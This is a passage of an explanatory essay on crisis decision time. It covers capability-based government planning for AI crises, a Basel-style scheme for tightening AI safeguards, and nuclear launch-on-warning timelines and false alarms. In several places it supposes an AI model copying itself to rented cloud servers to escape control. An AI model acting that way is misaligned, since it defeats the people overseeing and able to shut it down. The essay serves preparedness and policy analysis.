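In the invented example with a 36-month window, cutting the time to decide from 10 months to 2 moved the latest start from month 8 to month 16. An agency with standing legal authority might save that much. If the agency has also drafted the rule and trained inspectors, so that time-to-action falls from 12 months to 5, the latest start moves to month 23. But if it must wait four months for the legislature to vote on funding before sending the inspectors out, the government loses four of the 15 months it had gained.

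A trigger saves little time if no response has been prepared. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments need to know who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before AI crosses a dangerous threshold. It also points out that AI companies have published substantially different thresholds, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

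### Preparing responses without ranking threats

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the resulting preparations failed against COVID-19 because they didn't account for spread by people without symptoms. The UK's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider extremely unlikely, so it could exclude many dangers from advanced AI.

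Mengesha and colleagues propose *capability-based planning*, which defence planners already use. Planners collect very different scenarios and work out what a government would have to be able to do in each, rather than ranking threats by likelihood. Suppose an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented cloud computers. Someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. Officials can check today whether they could do these things, without knowing how likely the scenario is.

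The method covers four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations. They also listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, they ask whether it would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. Answering the second question means comparing a response time with a window, but the answer can only be yes or no.

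In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of them in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes. If each capability required in such a scenario had an independent 95% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 were ready would be only 54%.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies the researchers tried, so a government could start with these before deciding which threats matter most. Both capabilities did much worse when the researchers counted only those that could change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed models. A government that prepared only the most widely useful capabilities could be well coordinated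 but unable to stop the danger.

These ratings are weak evidence because the researchers did the rating themselves and rated each capability at most twice. The method also shows what to prepare but not when to start funding it. But some preparation is cheap. For example, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when they already needed them.

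### Tightening the rules when AI improves quickly

AI companies can also tighten safeguards before a crisis begins. Mehta (2026) borrows this idea in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Regulators can require banks to hold more capital to absorb losses when lending grows unusually fast, and relax the requirement when lending slows. Mehta proposes that AI companies strengthen the safeguards on their internal systems when capabilities surge.

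The safeguards for each model would depend partly on a rough measure of the damage it could do:

C × A × R.

C is the effective computation that went into training the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1. With invented values of C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.1, the score is 8. If the company connects the model to more of its software and R rises to 0.5, the score increases to 40 without any new training. The company might then have to isolate the model from networks, restrict its tools, slow its deployment or bring in independent auditors. Models that had undergone little testing, or that behaved inconsistently under pressure, would also need stronger safeguards.

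A "Capability Surge Index" would track how fast the scores were rising across the leading companies. Regulators would have to respond to the index publicly, but they could decide not to tighten the rules. Because the index measures past growth, it would be slow to show a sudden jump. Mehta therefore adds a faster trigger that lets controls tighten at once if a model crosses a danger threshold agreed in advance.

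Agreeing on these rules beforehand would save regulators from negotiating new ones during a surge. Mehta also expects rules that relax in calm periods to survive changes of government better than rules that only get stricter. But a dangerous model doesn't become safer when progress slows. Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced or widely deployed systems, so a model's score can fall just because a competitor has built a more autonomous one.

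Companies would have an incentive to manipulate the scores. Banks have done this by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models, and regulators responded by limiting how far those models could lower a bank's estimated risk. Mehta proposes similar limits, with standard scoring tables and outside audits.

Mehta acknowledges that the banking analogy also has limits. Credit cycles last years, but AI capabilities can surge within weeks, which leaves supervisors much less time to judge what is happening. If bank safeguards fail, a central bank can lend emergency money, but no equivalent rescue exists for an AI system that has spread out of control. Nobody has tested the proposal, and neither of the two US agencies Mehta suggests for the job can require companies to report.

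### How many minutes a president has

All these preparations make a response faster. In a nuclear emergency, people can already respond so fast that they might act before they know what is happening, so giving them longer to decide may be safer.

The United States can launch its land-based nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before the attacking missiles land, an option usually known as *launch on warning* or launch under attack. The window closes when the incoming warheads destroy the missiles in their silos. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast could take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

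The next table gives times for an attack with land-based missiles. They come from *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) and from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) and an interview with Welna (2017).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | almost at once |
| An early-warning team judges whether it is real | 3 minutes |
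| Radars confirm the missiles in flight | about 10 minutes after launch |
| A commander briefs the president on the options | as little as 30 seconds |
| The president decides | 6 minutes or less |
| The Pentagon sends the order and crews launch | under 5 minutes |

Advisers also have to join the call. In exercises and real incidents, Blair reports, sometimes none of them did so in time.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (Lewis) gives two to three minutes at best, the Congressional Research Service gives less than ten, and a 2012 report quoted in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* (Brown and Lewis) gives at most twelve. The estimates probably differ because analysts allow different amounts of time for checking the warning and launching the missiles. If a submarine attacked from near the coast, allowing five minutes to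 launch missiles in response would leave ten for everything else, including detection.

### The false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, so it didn't look like a local fault. Crews went to their nuclear bombers. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

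The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. At three in the morning, William Odom, a military assistant, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but waited for confirmation before calling him. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

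The archive places these calls in the November alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, when NORAD's computers produced another false warning, apparently because of a faulty 46-cent chip. In either case, Brzezinski took a few minutes to check and so avoided waking the president with a false report of nuclear war.

In November, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow entered the live warning system, which sent the false data to the other command centres. Their screens agreed only because they all showed this data. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the radars provided an independent check, and staff at the sites told the warning centre that they saw no attack. Officers had been sceptical from the start because tensions with the Soviet Union were fairly low that month.

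The month before, on 3 October, a warning system had reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon, which left much less time to check. Odom later told Brzezinski that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, point out that officers identified every past false missile warning before a president had to decide whether to launch. That record is some evidence that the checks work, but not that they are very reliable. At least five false alarms in 1979 and 1980 ended safely. Even if the checks failed one time in ten, they would have a 59% chance of handling five alarms without a failure.

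### Taking missiles off alert

Making it physically impossible to launch missiles within minutes would give a president longer to decide. Brown and Lewis describe proposals to disconnect missiles with a safety switch, cover the silos with several metres of soil, or store the warheads somewhere else. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, the US government rejected this approach, arguing that in a crisis a country might attack before its opponent had finished putting its missiles back on alert. Leaders could therefore face a new deadline for getting their missiles ready to launch.

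Brown and Lewis would instead keep some forces on alert but change the plans, with the president telling the military to prepare to retaliate over the days after an attack. Wright would remove launch on warning from US war plans altogether, so the country would have no reason to rush missiles back on alert. Blair would also eliminate the silo-based missiles and rely mainly on submarines, whose crews can wait months for orders.

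In a study that Congress required, Chambers and colleagues recommended keeping the option of a fast launch. They argue that it helps deter an attack, because an enemy can't be sure of destroying the land-based missiles on the ground or of controlling what happens next. They recognise that haste could lead a president to launch by mistake, but they also say that waiting too long could allow further enemy strikes that a faster American attack might have prevented.

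Wright replies that submarines provide enough deterrence on their own. In 2015, an attack that destroyed all 450 silo-based missiles would still have left about 1,050 warheads on submarines. Wright thinks it absurd that Russia would fear retaliation with 1,500 warheads but not with 1,050. In 1979, Odom doubted the military value of a fast launch because the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" (National Security Archive, 2019). The Council on Foreign Relations notes that any nuclear explosion on US territory would be catastrophic, but launching American missiles wouldn't stop warheads already in flight.

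Wright's comparison is convincing if the submarines can still receive orders after an attack, but there is serious doubt that they can. Blair considers the US command system acutely vulnerable and would make protecting it the top priority for new nuclear spending. Chambers and colleagues also want to make it more resilient. A president who could count on the system to survive would have less reason to decide within minutes, even if launch on warning remained available.

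The two sides still disagree about how much a fast-launch option deters a deliberate attack and how much it raises the risk of accidental war. Suppose a convincing false alarm reaches a president once every 50 years and 1% of such alarms lead to a launch. The chance of accidental war would then be 1 in 5,000 a year. If the two kinds of war would be equally bad, the option is worth keeping only if it lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than that. Both the alarm rate and the 1% figure are invented, and the historical record is far too short to estimate the real values.

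### AI in warning systems

Better analysis of warning data could give a president more time without any change to missiles or war plans. Agahi writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. The US military's strategy is to link nuclear command to a broader network in which AI helps commanders interpret incoming data, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that militaries are adding AI before the necessary safeguards exist and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

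If software cut the early-warning team's assessment from three minutes to one, the president could have two more minutes to think. But commanders might use those minutes to present more options, or come to expect a faster decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that some military uses of automation may leave less time for verification and political judgement. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

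AI could also make separate checks less independent. The United States compares satellite and radar data because the two systems work on different physical principles and are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 checks. If the errors are independent, both are wrong once in a million checks. If the same AI model interprets both and makes a shared error once in 10,000 checks, both are wrong about 100 times as often. The false warning would look well supported, as it did in 1979 when several command centres displayed the same false data.

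A human check doesn't help if the person repeats the AI's mistake. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, according to a CNN story republished in nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely and caught the mistake. If a missile had appeared to be on its way, they might not have had time to check again.

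*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI will shorten decision times in regional wars, but says better warning and communication tools could offset the danger or even reverse it. Whether AI gives leaders more useful time depends on how often it is wrong and on whether the remaining checks can catch its errors.

### When a faster decision is safer

A fast response is easier to justify if people can undo it. If the alarm is false, an agency that patches a server within three days, or health officials who investigate a suspected outbreak within a week, may waste some effort, but a country that launches a nuclear missile cannot recall it.

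The earlier rule for choosing between acting and waiting shows how much this matters. Suppose that waiting to check an alarm raises the chance of responding too late by 10 percentage points, and that checking reveals whether the alarm is real. If an unnecessary response would do a hundredth of the harm that a timely one would prevent, acting immediately is better once the alarm has more than a 9% chance of being real. The threshold rises to 91% if an unnecessary response would do as much harm as a timely one would prevent, as a mistaken nuclear launch might.

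Responding faster also leaves less time to notice problems with the response. For example, emergency powers that legislators approve in a hurry may be easy to misuse. Mehta warns that a government could use AI companies' safety reports for surveillance, or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. The proposal therefore limits how officials may use the reports, and includes review by judges and *sunset clauses*, under which the powers expire unless legislators renew them.

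Without sunset clauses, emergency arrangements can outlast the reasons for them. In the mid-2000s, the US government based its emergency planning on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues report that, long after the threats had changed, these scenarios still shaped the list of capabilities the country needed. Missile alert levels have been similarly hard to change. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both called for taking missiles off high alert while running for president, but neither administration did so. However, a useful power with a sunset clause could expire while legislators argue about renewing it, which would slow the response again.

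In some emergencies, people can take a quick, reversible step and make the irreversible decision later. During the November 1979 alarm, crews reached their bombers within minutes, and commanders could stand them down once they knew there was no attack. Similarly, a company could disconnect a suspect AI system from the internet immediately and take longer to decide whether to delete it. If the AI might copy itself elsewhere within minutes, waiting for a meeting before disconnecting it would be much riskier than waiting to delete it.

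But even a reversible step can frighten others into acting. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and go on alert themselves, and a US defence official could not promise that they wouldn't.
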